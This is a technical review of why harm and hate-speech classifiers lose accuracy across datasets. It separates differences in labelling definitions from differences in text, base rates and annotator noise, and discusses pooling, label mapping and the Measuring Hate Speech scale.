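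In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison using safety filters for image generators. They had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts in five English dialects, keeping the content the same. One filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African-American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Random typos that changed the prompts by a similar amount, as measured by a text-embedding model, had almost no effect on false alarms. So the filter was reacting to features of the dialects and not simply to unusual text.

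The penalty varied by classifier and dialect. NSFW-T flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in standard English. OpenAI's moderation service had almost no false alarms in any dialect, but it caught 26.9% of the harmful prompts in African-American English, compared with 30.0% in standard English. No native speakers checked the rewritten prompts, which may contain stereotyped versions of the dialects.

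Kim and colleagues also retrained the type of model behind NSFW-T on different mixtures of their prompts. When they trained it only on standard English, the false-alarm rate in the other dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 points on average. When 1% of the training prompts were in those dialects, the gap fell below 0.2 points. Real data would probably require a larger share of dialect prompts, because the harmful and harmless prompts in this experiment came from different collections and were easy to tell apart.

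The training prompts that produced the 11.5-point gap contained no dialect, while the Davidson dataset over-represents African-American English. Both sets of training data had too little harmless text in the dialect. The bias extends beyond classifiers. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences less often on African-American texts.

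### Harm that the search never finds

A team's definition may cover a type of harm that its search never finds. In the notation used so far, f_A(x) = 1 for those texts, but p_A(x) = 0. Annotators never label these texts, so the classifier has no examples of this harm to learn from. If the harmless class is large and varied, the classifier will usually label them harmless, even though the team's definition counts them as harmful.

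A dataset collected entirely by searching for recognised "hate words" contains no hate speech without them. Rahman and colleagues built their dataset without a keyword filter, and it has about 15 hateful tweets without a listed hate word for every 100 with one. BERT caught 65 of the 119 hateful test tweets with a listed word but only 4 of the 15 without one, even though it had seen some examples of the second kind in training. Fifteen tweets are too few for a precise estimate.

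Commercial systems have similar weaknesses. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five moderation services. All five missed implicit hate and flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate. Sabadin and colleagues argue that both kinds of error come from judging harm by vocabulary instead of by what a message does. Biased sampling could produce this pattern, but neither study traces the errors to training data.

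Rahman and colleagues propose two alternatives to keyword search. In pooling, which they used for their own dataset, classifiers trained on older datasets pick out the tweets to label. This finds some hateful tweets that contain no hate words, but misses harm that none of the older classifiers detects. In active learning, annotators label a few examples, a classifier trained on them chooses what to label next, and the cycle repeats. In a simulation on tweets that already had labels, this found about 80% of the hateful ones after half the labelling work. Active learning doesn't need older datasets, but the first examples can still influence which tweets it selects.

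HateDay offers the broadest test of what existing datasets leave out, because its tweets were sampled at random. Tonneau and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Its mean over all models and languages was 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay. Part of this drop comes from the much lower share of hate in a random sample.

The clearest gap was in political hate. In two thirds of the languages and countries, it made up a much larger share of real hate speech than of the hate researchers had collected. In 10 of 12 cases, it was also over-represented among the hateful tweets that the best model missed. Models did better where the groups covered by existing datasets more closely matched the groups actually attacked (correlation 0.76), while the amount of training data had no significant link with performance. This evidence is suggestive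 at best, because there were only 12 cases and India, where the match was relatively good, also had the most hate speech, which by itself raises average precision.

Classifiers may miss some political hate because of how their training data defines hate, not just how it was sampled. HateDay's annotators labelled "Greens are vermin" as hateful, but the same tweet would be labelled harmless under a definition that protects only groups such as races and religions. A classifier trained on labels that follow that definition would learn to treat the tweet as harmless, even if its training data included thousands of political tweets.

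## How to tell a difference in definition from a difference in data

A classifier may fail to flag "Greens are vermin" because the definition behind its training labels doesn't count the sentence as harmful, or because its training data contains too few political tweets. The error looks the same in either case, but the two causes need different remedies.

### A limit on the error on a second dataset

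Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on error that puts the two causes in separate terms. Let H be the class of classifiers that a given type of model could become through training. For any h in H, trained on dataset A and used on dataset B,

ε_B(h) ≤ ε_A(h) + ½ d(p_A, p_B) + λ

- ε_A(h) and ε_B(h) are h's error rates, the shares of texts in A and B that it labels wrongly.
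- d(p_A, p_B) is the divergence between the texts, as far as classifiers in H can register it. Take two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree with each other on A's texts and on B's. The divergence is twice the largest such gap that any pair produces.
- λ is the lowest sum ε_A(h) + ε_B(h) that any single classifier in H can reach.

The version for finite samples adds a term that shrinks as the number of texts grows.

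The divergence can be estimated without harm labels. A common method is to train a classifier to tell A's texts from B's. If it misclassifies a share e of them, with equally many from each dataset, half of a simpler version of the divergence is 1 − 2e. Wikipedia comments and tweets are easy to tell apart, so e might be 5%, which gives 0.90. An upper limit of 90% or more on the error rate is too high to be a useful forecast, so the bound is more useful as a list of what can go wrong.

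Ben-David and colleagues concentrated on the divergence because they expected the labelling rules to differ little. They give the example of passing a spam filter from one user to another, assuming the two mostly agree about what spam is. Makers of harm datasets often disagree about what harm is, which puts a positive lower bound on λ.

Suppose two teams label the same texts, so that p_A = p_B and the divergence is zero. On a text where f_A(x) ≠ f_B(x), the classifier gives one answer, and that answer is wrong under one of the two rules. Adding up over all texts gives, for every h,

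ε_A(h) + ε_B(h) ≥ P(f_A(x) ≠ f_B(x))

So λ is at least the share of texts on which the rules disagree. This holds for any function of the text, so a larger model, which widens H, can't bring λ below that share. More training data can bring h closer to f_A, but it doesn't change how often f_A and f_B disagree. When law students relabelled 70 posts for Luo and colleagues, at least 36% of the labels changed. On those posts, any classifier's error rates under the old and new labels must therefore add up to at least 36%, so at least one of them must be 18% or more.

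If the texts differ too, only those that could appear in both datasets contribute to this floor. Two datasets with opposite rules and no texts in common could have a λ of zero, because one classifier could apply A's rule to Wikipedia comments and B's rule to tweets. A low λ therefore doesn't prove that two datasets share a definition.

The error floor also disappears if the input indicates which rule applies, for example by including the dataset's name or its written definition of harm. The classifier can then follow f_A in one case and f_B in the other, although it still has to learn which name or definition goes with which rule. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) warns that a definition with fixed wording can end up only identifying its dataset. A model could then respond to the wording as it would to the dataset's name, without applying the definition.

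### A perfect classifier with an F1 of 0.40

Suppose annotators label 200 of 1,000 posts offensive under one rule, and 50 of those 200 hateful under a narrower one. This nesting is common, and Yin and Zubiaga place hate speech inside both offensive and abusive language. Suppose also that a classifier that detects offensive language perfectly is scored on hate speech, and one that detects hate speech perfectly is scored on offensive language.

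| | Offensive-language classifier scored on "hate" | Hate classifier scored on "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 0 |
| Missed | 0 | 150 |
| Correctly passed | 800 | 800 |
| Precision | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Macro F1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |

F1 is the same in both directions because it equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN count correct flags, false flags and misses, and swapping the datasets only exchanges FP and FN. Macro F1 falls by 34 points, from 1.00 to 0.66, even though each classifier labels every post correctly by its own rule. That is nearly twice the average loss in Swamy and colleagues' matrix. The rules disagree on 150 posts, so λ is at least 0.15, and both classifiers achieve that minimum.

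Real class sizes can make the effect much worse. To compare Davidson with other datasets, Fortuna and colleagues merged its hateful and offensive classes into one called "toxicity". The merged class holds about 20,600 tweets, of which 1,430 are hateful. A classifier that detected this toxicity perfectly but was scored on hate speech alone would have a precision of 0.07 and a macro F1 of about 0.22. That macro F1 is lower than the 0.28 and 0.33 that Gröndahl and colleagues got on Davidson from classifiers trained on Waseem. Scores that low therefore don't by themselves show that a classifier learned nothing.

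### The same classifier at 40% and at 1%

Precision falls as harmful posts become rarer, and it can drop sharply at the rates found in random samples even if the definition and the model stay the same. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful posts (its sensitivity, or recall) and passes 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). The table shows its results on 10,000 posts from a focused sample where 40% are harmful, close to HatEval's share, and on 10,000 posts where 1% are harmful, close to the share in HateDay's random tweets.

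| | 40% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged | 3,600 of 4,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 300 of 6,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| F1 on harmful posts | 0.91 | 0.26 |

Someone who knows both base rates can correct for a difference between them by weighting each harmful text in B by p_A(y = 1) / p_B(y = 1) and each harmless text by p_A(y = 0) / p_B(y = 0). The weighted scores are the ones B would have given at A's base rate.

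Often nobody knows B's base rate, because nobody has labelled B. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate it from the classifier's own output. With two classes, the share r of B's texts that the classifier flags is

r = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

where π is the unknown share of harmful texts. Solving for π gives (r − 0.05) / 0.85 for the classifier above. If it flags 5.85% of B, the estimate is 1%. At low base rates the result is fragile. If specificity on B were really 0.94, the classifier would flag 6.84% and the estimate would more than double, to 2.2%.

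The method assumes that harmful texts look the same in both datasets, that harmless texts do too, and that only their proportions differ (p(x | y) stays fixed). It also needs a classifier that flags harmful texts at a different rate from harmless ones, and training data with examples of every class that occurs in B. Lipton and colleagues point out that the task is impossible without some assumption about what stays fixed.

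A change of definition breaks the assumption, and the output doesn't show it. In the nested example, the offensive-language classifier flags 20% of the posts no matter which rule the second team used. The method would estimate that 20% are hateful, when the true share is 5%.

In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) compare this assumption with the rival assumption that posts with the same classifier score are equally likely to be harmful in both datasets. They simulated data under each assumption and applied both estimators.

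| What stayed fixed in the simulation | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming fixed p(score \| y) | Estimate assuming fixed p(y \| score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(score \| y) | Strong | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| p(score \| y) | Weak | 60% | 61% | 24% |
| p(y \| score) | Strong | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| p(y \| score) | Weak | 33% | 98% | 33% |

A wrong choice does less damage with a strong classifier, but a weak one can be off by more than 60 points. HatEval over-represents tweets already labelled hateful, which comes close to keeping p(x | y), the distribution of texts within each label, fixed. Lipton and colleagues' method assumes this distribution is fixed, so it would be a poor fit when a team changes its search terms, which usually changes what its harmful texts are like.

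### Labelling one sample under both guidelines

The most direct test is to relabel a few hundred texts from each dataset under both A's guidelines and B's. Assigning annotators to guidelines at random helps keep differences between annotators from being mistaken for differences between the guidelines. Two independent groups should work under each set of guidelines, because disagreement between groups with the same instructions shows how much noise to expect.

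These labels supply the piece that cross-dataset matrices lack, which is the classifier's error on B's texts judged by A's rule. Here is an invented case:

| Texts | Labelling rule | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 8% |
| B | A | 13% |
| B | B | 25% |

The error rises by 17 points. Five of those points come from the change of texts, since the rule is the same in the first two rows, and the other 12 come from the change of rule. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the general form of this split and extends it to subgroups, which could show, for instance, that posts about one target group account for most of the increase in error.

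The 12-point loss can understate how far the definitions differ, because some of the classifier's mistakes under A's rule may be correct under B's and offset part of the loss. Evaluations should therefore also report how often the two guidelines disagree.

The next step is to reweight for base rates, which also removes part of the five points if harmful texts, under A's rule, make up a different share of B than of A. After that, it helps to compare F1 with a measure of ranking, usually ROC AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and it doesn't change when only the base rate changes.

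In the nested example, a classifier that answers only yes or no has an AUC of 0.92 on hate speech, because each hateful post scores higher than the 800 inoffensive posts and the same as the 150 that are merely offensive. If the classifier gives graded scores and every hateful post scores above all the others, its AUC is 1, and raising the threshold would make it classify hate speech perfectly. But changing the threshold can't fix a disagreement about who counts as a target. If a classifier gives "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive" the same score, it will get one of them wrong under Waseem's rule at any threshold.

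Whatever loss is left on B's texts under A's rule, after these corrections, comes from the texts themselves.

| Result | Likely cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The two guidelines disagree much more often than two groups using the same guideline | Definitional mismatch | New labels under B's guidelines |
| Recall and specificity hold, but precision falls | Base-rate shift | A threshold chosen for B's base rate |
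| AUC stays high, but F1 is low even after reweighting | A badly placed threshold, perhaps because B's rule is a stricter or looser version of A's | A new threshold, set on labelled texts from B |
| AUC is low on B's texts even under A's rule | Unfamiliar texts | Training texts more like B's, labelled under A's rule |

Several rows can apply at once. The test also measures only how the new annotators interpret the guidelines. Other annotators labeled the original datasets, so it helps to check how well the new labels under A's guidelines reproduce A's published ones. For many datasets this isn't possible, because outsiders can't get the guidelines.

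### When noise is as large as the disagreement

Let n be the rate at which two groups using the same guidelines disagree, and D the observed disagreement between the two guidelines. If noise affects all texts equally and independently, the true disagreement δ between the rules satisfies

D = n + δ(1 − 2n), so δ = (D − n) / (1 − 2n)

If the raw disagreement D is 25% and the noise rate n is 20%, the estimated difference in definition δ is only about 8%. With 200 texts, the margin of error on δ is more than 10 points either way, so the definitions might not differ at all. The formula is rough because real noise is concentrated in contested posts, but a raw disagreement of 25% is weak evidence of a difference in definition until someone has measured n.

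This much label noise is normal. *Digital Guardians* (2025) reports that rechecking a German test set of 1,592 reader comments against the dataset's own guidelines changed 201 labels, or 13%. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), three of the researchers relabelled hate speech data under a single United Nations definition, and their agreement was only 0.52 (Krippendorff's alpha).

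An experiment by Korre and colleagues shows how noise in the labels can be mistaken for a difference in definition. They trained a classifier on Davidson's hate speech labels and tested it on other Davidson tweets, where it matched 82% of the original labels. When crowd workers relabelled these tweets using Davidson's own definition of hate speech, the match fell to 64%. With a definition of "toxic" taken from Jigsaw, it fell only to 75%. The match therefore fell further when only the annotators changed than when the definition changed too. The test sets were small, but someone who had tried only the "toxic" definition might have attributed the whole 7-point drop to the change in definition.

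### Studies that isolate part of the loss

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko kept the numbers of toxic and harmless Wikipedia comments equal while they tripled the training set from 10,000 to 30,000, and average accuracy on each class of tweets stayed the same. The bound predicts this if λ or the divergence, rather than a shortage of data, limits the result. Changing the ratio of toxic to harmless comments from 1:10 to 1:1 produced more false alarms but moved macro F1 only from 0.899 to 0.896, so a study that reported only F1 would have missed them.

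The results don't show whether the broad definition of toxicity or the shortage of relevant examples hurt the classifier more on racist and sexist tweets. The classifier caught every sexist tweet in a topic made up of explicit swearing, but only 26% of sexist tweets overall. The tweets it missed might not be toxic under the Wikipedia definition, or they might be toxic in a form that was rare in its training data. Labeling those tweets under the Wikipedia definition would have separated these two explanations.

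*Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) came closer to giving two datasets the same labeller. GPT-4o relabelled training examples that seemed to cause mistakes on a trusted set of 500 sentences. In one condition it relabelled such examples only in the training dataset, and in another it relabelled them in both the training and test datasets. Each test used 500 harmful and 500 harmless texts, so base rates can't explain the results.

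Relabelling both the training and test data gave a higher F1 in 11 of 12 transfers between Waseem, Davidson, Founta and HateXplain. The average gain was 1.8 points. The gain was largest on Waseem (3.4 points), where the procedure had selected about half of the tweets, and smallest on Davidson (0.6 points), where it had selected 6%. This pattern suggests that inconsistent labels cause some of the loss. Their effect is probably larger than these figures, since most labels in three of the four datasets were unchanged. But a test set partly labelled by GPT-4o may simply be easier for a classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels. Most scores on Davidson and HateXplain also remained below those from the original data.

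### Without new labels

If nobody can relabel the texts, a statistical method can use the region where the two datasets overlap. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, train an auxiliary classifier to tell A's texts from B's and give most weight to those it can't place. This defines a shared distribution S, with density proportional to p_A p_B / (p_A + p_B). Let R_A(x) and R_B(x) be the model's expected error on text x under each dataset's labels. The change in error then splits into three parts:

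ε_B − ε_A = (E_S[R_A] − E_A[R_A]) + E_S[R_B − R_A] + (E_B[R_B] − E_S[R_B])

The middle part measures concept shift, because it compares the two labelling rules on the same mix of texts. The first part is large if the shared texts were already hard for the model in A. The last part is large if the model does badly on texts that are common in B and rare in A, in which case the remedy is to collect and label such texts.

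Cai and colleagues applied this to census records and satellite images. It would be harder to apply to harm datasets, because a set of Wikipedia comments and a set of tweets may share few texts that the auxiliary classifier can't assign to one set or the other. Whether two texts count as the same also depends on how the model represents them. If the representation hardly separates "women" from "men", two sentences with different targets will count as the same text, and a difference in who gets attacked will look like a difference in definition. The middle part also includes annotator noise, since the labels come from different people.

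### What domain adaptation can't repair

Domain adaptation methods fit a classifier to new texts with few or no labels for them. Some give more weight to the training texts that resemble the new ones, and others train the model so that its internal representations of the two datasets are similar. Both target the divergence term and leave λ unchanged. In the nested example, the 1,000 posts are the same whether the second team is labelling offensive language or hate, so no method given only the posts can determine which. The problem also occurs outside harm detection. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which concept shift was the main cause of lost performance across a wide range of real datasets.

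*Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) compares several ways of adapting BERT from one dataset to another. It tests all six transfers between Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain, training the model on one dataset and moving it to another.

| Adaptation to the new dataset | Human labels used | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.672 |
| Training on BERT's own confident predictions | 0 | 0.647 |
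| Training on LLaMA-3's confident predictions | 0 | 0.861 |
| Language-model help plus human labels, best variant per transfer | 2,000 | 0.914 |

Training BERT on its own predictions made it slightly worse, as expected, because the old rule's mistakes became the new training labels. Training it on LLaMA-3's labels raised AUC by 19 points. LLaMA-3 produced those labels by answering a hate speech question in ten wordings, without learning from any of the new dataset's labels, unless they were in its original training data. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from unfamiliar texts or quirks of the first dataset, and less from definitions specific to the second. Human labels, which could supply those definitions, added another 5 points, though some of that gain must come from correcting LLaMA-3's errors. The 5-point figure is also slightly inflated, because Shubeli and colleagues picked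 the best variant by its test score. It took 200 to 800 human labels, depending on the transfer, to beat the best method that used none.

The experiment probably understates how much definitions matter. To get two classes, Shubeli and colleagues left out Davidson's offensive tweets unless at least one annotator had called them hateful, and they dropped the HateXplain posts that most annotators had labelled offensive. A rule for offensive language and a rule for hate speech would disagree most often on those posts.

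## What happens when label schemes are mapped, merged or split

Researchers who combine datasets have to decide what to do with classes that only some of the datasets have. They have treated the roughly 19,200 tweets labelled offensive in the Davidson dataset differently. Swamy and colleagues counted them as abusive, which makes 83% of the dataset positive. Gröndahl and colleagues counted them as harmless, which leaves 6% positive. *What Did You Learn To Hate?* (Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues, 2023) dropped them, so 26% of the remaining tweets are positive. Classifiers described as "trained on Davidson" may therefore have learned different rules.

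### Mapping labels with a conversion table

Fortuna and colleagues published a table that converts the labels of six datasets into common ones. Davidson's "offensive" class keeps its name when used alone. When they merge it with the hate speech class, they call the result "toxicity", which is also the common label for Jigsaw/Kaggle's "toxic" comments. They mention that "aggression" or "abuse" would also have worked. But the name determines which classes a reader will treat as equivalent. Under "aggression", the merged class of Davidson's tweets would have shared a label with TRAC's Facebook posts instead of with Jigsaw/Kaggle's Wikipedia comments.

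Suppose a tweet quotes a rap lyric that contains a sexist word. Davidson's annotators would call it offensive, and the table would convert that label to "toxic". In Jigsaw/Kaggle, "toxic" presumably depends on whether a comment would make people leave a discussion. Nobody asked Davidson's annotators about that, and a lyric shared between friends might not make anyone leave. The merged label also doesn't show which tweets were hate speech.

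A conversion table relies on the official relations between labels, which annotators may not have followed. In Jigsaw/Kaggle, "all comments labelled toxic" and "all comments with any of the six labels" should be the same set, but 317 comments are marked obscene and not toxic, so they belong only to the second. Those comments count as harmless if the harmful class is built from the toxic label alone, but harmful if it is built from all six labels. The inconsistency is small but easy to miss, because both conversions are consistent with the official relations.

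Mapping works only from finer labels to coarser ones. In *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets*, Jin, Wanner and colleagues (2023) mapped the target groups in SBIC to Waseem's two classes. Posts about women and LGBT people became "sexist", and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and Asian people became "racist". They could not map Waseem's classes to SBIC's target groups, because the label "racist" doesn't record which group a tweet attacks.

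### Training on pooled datasets

Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, merged 13 datasets into a collection of 83,230 English tweets, a third of them hateful. Several of their conversion rules changed what the sources had counted as hate. They counted an offensive tweet in OLID as hateful if it was aimed at a group, assuming that the group was probably a protected one, so an insult to a political party would count as hateful. Where a dataset included each annotator's vote, they accepted a label that at least two annotators had chosen, even if most had not.

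They then fine-tuned four language models on the full pool, on the best single dataset for each model, and on a mixed sample from the pool the same size as that dataset. The table shows average macro F1 over 12 test sets. The figures in parentheses, calculated from the published scores, leave out a dataset about prejudice against East Asians.

| Model | Full pool | Best single dataset | Mixed sample of the same size |
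|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 0.701 (0.712) | 0.583 (0.624) | 0.686 (0.700) |
| TimeLMs | 0.707 (0.710) | 0.610 (0.657) | 0.640 (0.654) |
| RoBERTa | 0.697 (0.700) | 0.601 (0.639) | 0.628 (0.636) |
| BERT | 0.679 (0.696) | 0.572 (0.606) | 0.614 (0.625) |

Training on the full pool beat training on the best single dataset by 10 to 12 points. Training on the mixed samples also did better, by 3 to 10 points, and Antypas and Camacho-Collados conclude that diverse training data helps even when the amount of data stays the same.

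The East Asian dataset accounts for much of that second result. After conversion, 97% of its tweets are labelled hateful, so a program that flags everything scores 0.49 on it. The classifiers trained on a single dataset scored between 0.10 and 0.20 because they flagged too little. BERT trained on the full pool scored 0.49, no better than flagging everything. Without this dataset, the full pool still leads by 5 to 9 points, but the mixed samples have no advantage for TimeLMs or RoBERTa and only a small one for BERT.

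The pooled classifiers had also trained on part of every dataset in the average, so their scores show that one classifier can serve many known datasets fairly well but don't measure transfer to a new one. To test transfer, Antypas and Camacho-Collados built an independent test set from tweets posted on International Women's Day and the International Day Against Homophobia, Transphobia and Biphobia in 2022. On this set, the full pool beat the best single dataset by 4 points at most, and with BERT the two were level. The mixed samples, in which half the tweets were hateful, beat the full pool by 7 to 22 points.

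Neither result is firm. One person labelled the independent set, and it contains only 20 hateful tweets, so catching one more of them raises recall by 5 percentage points.

### Why pooling blurs definitions

Suppose dataset k contributes n_k texts to a pool, with distribution p_k and labelling rule f_k. A classifier that sees only the text, and not its source, will tend towards

p(y = 1 | x) = Σ n_k p_k(x) f_k(x) / Σ n_k p_k(x), summed over all datasets k.

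Pooling datasets averages their definitions of harm, weighted by how often each dataset contains texts like x. Nearly all datasets count an open threat against an ethnic group as harmful, so for such texts pooling just supplies more examples. It also weakens quirks such as Waseem's link between football and sexism, because the other datasets mostly label texts about football as harmless.

The definitions conflict on a text like "Men can't drive". If 600 such texts come from datasets that count attacks on men as harmful and 400 come from datasets that don't, a classifier trained on the merged data will estimate a 0.6 probability that such a text is harmful. It will then flag all 1,000 and be wrong about the 400 under their original definitions. Average scores can still rise because the definitions agree on most texts, but the classifier's boundary may match none of them.

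Merging datasets that define hate differently probably lowered one of the BERT scores that Antypas and Camacho-Collados report. One of their datasets covers hate towards political opponents, which many definitions leave out. BERT scored 0.735 on this dataset when trained on it alone, and 0.605 when trained on the full pool of datasets. The test set has only 59 hateful tweets, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

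Merging can also put harmful text in the harmless class. Bourgeade and colleagues point out that annotators labelled the Evalita dataset only for misogyny. A racist tweet that doesn't attack women counts as "not misogynous" there, and is treated as harmless after merging.

### Broad and narrow datasets

Bourgeade and colleagues compared two datasets that cover hate speech in general, Davidson and Founta, with others that cover only gender or race. They tested how many of about 6,200 implicitly hateful tweets each classifier caught, sorted by target. These are some of the results for T5, a language model from Google:

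| Target | Founta | Founta and Davidson | All eight training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 82% | 57% | 52% |
| Black people | 79% | 55% | 51% |
| Immigrants and refugees | 47% | 26% | 50% |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 63% | 33% | 32% |

Adding Davidson to Founta lowered recall on the implicit tweets by 17 to 30 points for every target group. Macro F1 stayed at 0.81 on Founta's test set and rose from 0.83 to 0.94 on Davidson's. A team that looked only at those two test sets would have concluded that pooling had helped. But all the implicit tweets were hateful, so the experiment can't show whether the pooled classifier also raised fewer false alarms.

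Pooling datasets on one topic looked better. T5 scored 0.67 on Evalita when trained on Evalita alone, and 0.83 when trained on four datasets about gender. Some of this gain may come from repeated tweets, since most of HatEval's tweets about women came from Evalita and a sister dataset. Even within a topic, adding a dataset can lower recall. When Bourgeade and colleagues removed Waseem's sexism data from the gender pool, recall on the implicit tweets rose for every target group.

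### One output per dataset

A model can learn from several datasets without merging their labels. It has a shared body g, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each dataset:

h_k(x) = σ(w_k · g(x) + b_k)

Here σ turns the result into a probability, and w_k and b_k are learned only from dataset k. All the datasets train the shared body, which can learn that a certain insult refers to women. Each output layer can then weight that information differently. This avoids the vote described above, because the model can give a separate answer for each of two conflicting rules.

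In 2018 Talat and colleagues trained such a model on three sets of annotations: the Waseem dataset, its 2016 extension and Davidson. According to Jin and colleagues, this helps prevent the model from fitting one dataset too closely. Yuan and Rizoiu (2025) used the method on more datasets for a similar reason. They argue that adding texts labelled under one definition only increases a model's bias towards that definition. When they trained their model on all datasets but one and tested it on the one left out, it outperformed other models in most cases, according to PsyPost's *new machine learning model finds hate tweeting mainly originates from right leaning*.

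The model is hard to use on a new platform, which has its own definition of harm and no output layer to match. The platform's staff must pick an existing layer, combine several or label enough texts to train another. The output layers also keep the faults of their training data. Waseem's layer learns only from Waseem's tweets, so it can still learn to associate football with sexism.

### Relabelling from category names

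Jin and colleagues tried to avoid both merged labels and new annotation. Their method, adapted from an earlier system called X-Class, needs only category names and unlabelled texts. It starts with a name such as "Muslim" and adds the words that occur in the most similar contexts. It then groups the texts by their similarity to these word lists, assigns each group a category, and trains BERT on the half of each category's texts with the most confident assignments. A team that changes its label scheme can supply new names and run the procedure again on the same texts.

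The new method was tested on the Waseem and SBIC datasets. From SBIC to Waseem, it reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for BERT trained on human labels and converted with the mapping. From Waseem to SBIC, where no mapping was possible, the new method reached 69.8%.

Jin and colleagues then changed one factor at a time to find out how much of the loss came from definitions. They treated each category's word list as its definition.

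| Texts used for training | Source of the word lists | Accuracy on SBIC | Macro F1 on SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | Waseem | 69.8% | 0.58 |
| Waseem | SBIC | 75.1% | 0.58 |
| SBIC | SBIC | 81.4% | 0.77 |

Definitions and texts contributed about equally to the gain in accuracy, at 5 and 6 points, but almost the whole gain in macro F1 came from the texts. The word "Asian" appears only four times in Waseem, always before "women" or "girls", so better word lists could not help the classifier find posts about Asian people. It never predicted that category, which macro F1 penalises heavily.

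The experiment covers only part of the problem, because every text in it was already labelled hateful and the classifier only had to identify the target group. A word list can separate posts about Muslims from posts about women, but it has no rule for whether an insult to men counts as hate. The low-cost relabelling therefore can't yet replace annotators where definitions of harm conflict.

### Storing components instead of a verdict

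Another way to make labels reusable is to split the verdict into parts. Annotators record who the target is, how severe the text is, what its author seems to intend and what kind of act it is, such as an insult or a threat. Software then computes the verdict from these labels using a written rule. The Hate Speech Criteria break a definition into similar decisions, and component labels record the facts needed to make those decisions for each text.

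*To Jev or Not?* (2026) gives the rules for several existing datasets in this form. For the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset, a text is hateful if

intent AND (support for a hateful entity OR (protected target AND hostile conduct))

Three other definitions require only that the text targets a group and is abusive. This shorter rule would miss text that praises a hate group without attacking anyone, which the longer rule covers.

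### The Measuring Hate Speech scale

The most developed example is the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, which Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, built as follows:

1. They described eight levels of speech, from replies that oppose hate, through neutral remarks, to support for genocide. They chose ten example comments for each level.
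2. They collected comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and selected about 50,000. Preliminary classifiers helped them over-sample likely hate and likely support for a group, but every comment had some chance of selection, whatever words it contained.
3. Annotators marked which groups a comment was about. The list included men, white people and heterosexual people.
4. For comments about a listed group, annotators answered ten questions. Nine had ordered answers, usually five, and covered sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, inferior status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, and whether the comment attacks or defends the group. The tenth asked directly whether it was hate speech.
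5. Each annotator received 20 new comments and six of the examples from step 1. Four people judged each new comment, while hundreds judged each example.

The shared comments link all the annotators, so a statistical model can compare the strictness of two people who never judged the same new comment. Kennedy and colleagues used a Rasch model, a type first developed for tests. In an exam, it estimates how able the pupils are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers. Here comments take the place of pupils, and the model also estimates how each annotator tends to answer:

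log (p_nijk / p_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

- p_nijk is the probability that annotator j gives comment n answer k on question i. Higher answers are more hateful.
- θ_n is the comment's hatefulness, the score the model is meant to find.
- δ_i is the question's difficulty. Few comments call for genocide, so that question has the highest value (3.11), while negative sentiment has the lowest (−2.62).
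- α_j is the annotator's reluctance to choose more hateful answers.
- τ_k is the additional difficulty of moving from answer k − 1 to answer k.

One example comment, which tells a "useless immigrant" to learn the language, has a score of 1.18. The difficulty is −0.94 for the insult question and 2.22 for the violence question. If τ_k is zero, an annotator with α = 0 who is choosing between two neighbouring answers would pick the more hateful one 89% of the time on insult and 26% on violence. A more reluctant annotator, with α = 1, would pick it 75% and 12% of the time. The model predicts milder answers from the second annotator, so those answers don't count as evidence that the comment is mild.

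This correction works for people who are consistently strict or lenient. It gives each person a single α, so it can't describe someone who is strict about insults to women and lenient about insults to men. It also can't correct a bias that all annotators share. If everyone reads African-American English as disrespectful, comments in that dialect will get higher scores. Kennedy and colleagues propose further tests for both problems.

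The scale doesn't clearly separate all eight levels of hate. Average scores rose with the intended level, but comments at the "hostility" and "dehumanisation" levels scored nearly the same, as did those at the "violence" and "genocide" levels. Answers to the questions about violence and genocide had a correlation of 0.93, so asking both added little information.

### Two policies, one set of labels

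A platform can choose its own threshold on the Rasch score, for example to remove only the most severe comments. But the score doesn't record who the target is, so two equally insulting comments, one about women and one about men, could have the same score. A platform whose policy protects only one of these groups needs the stored components.

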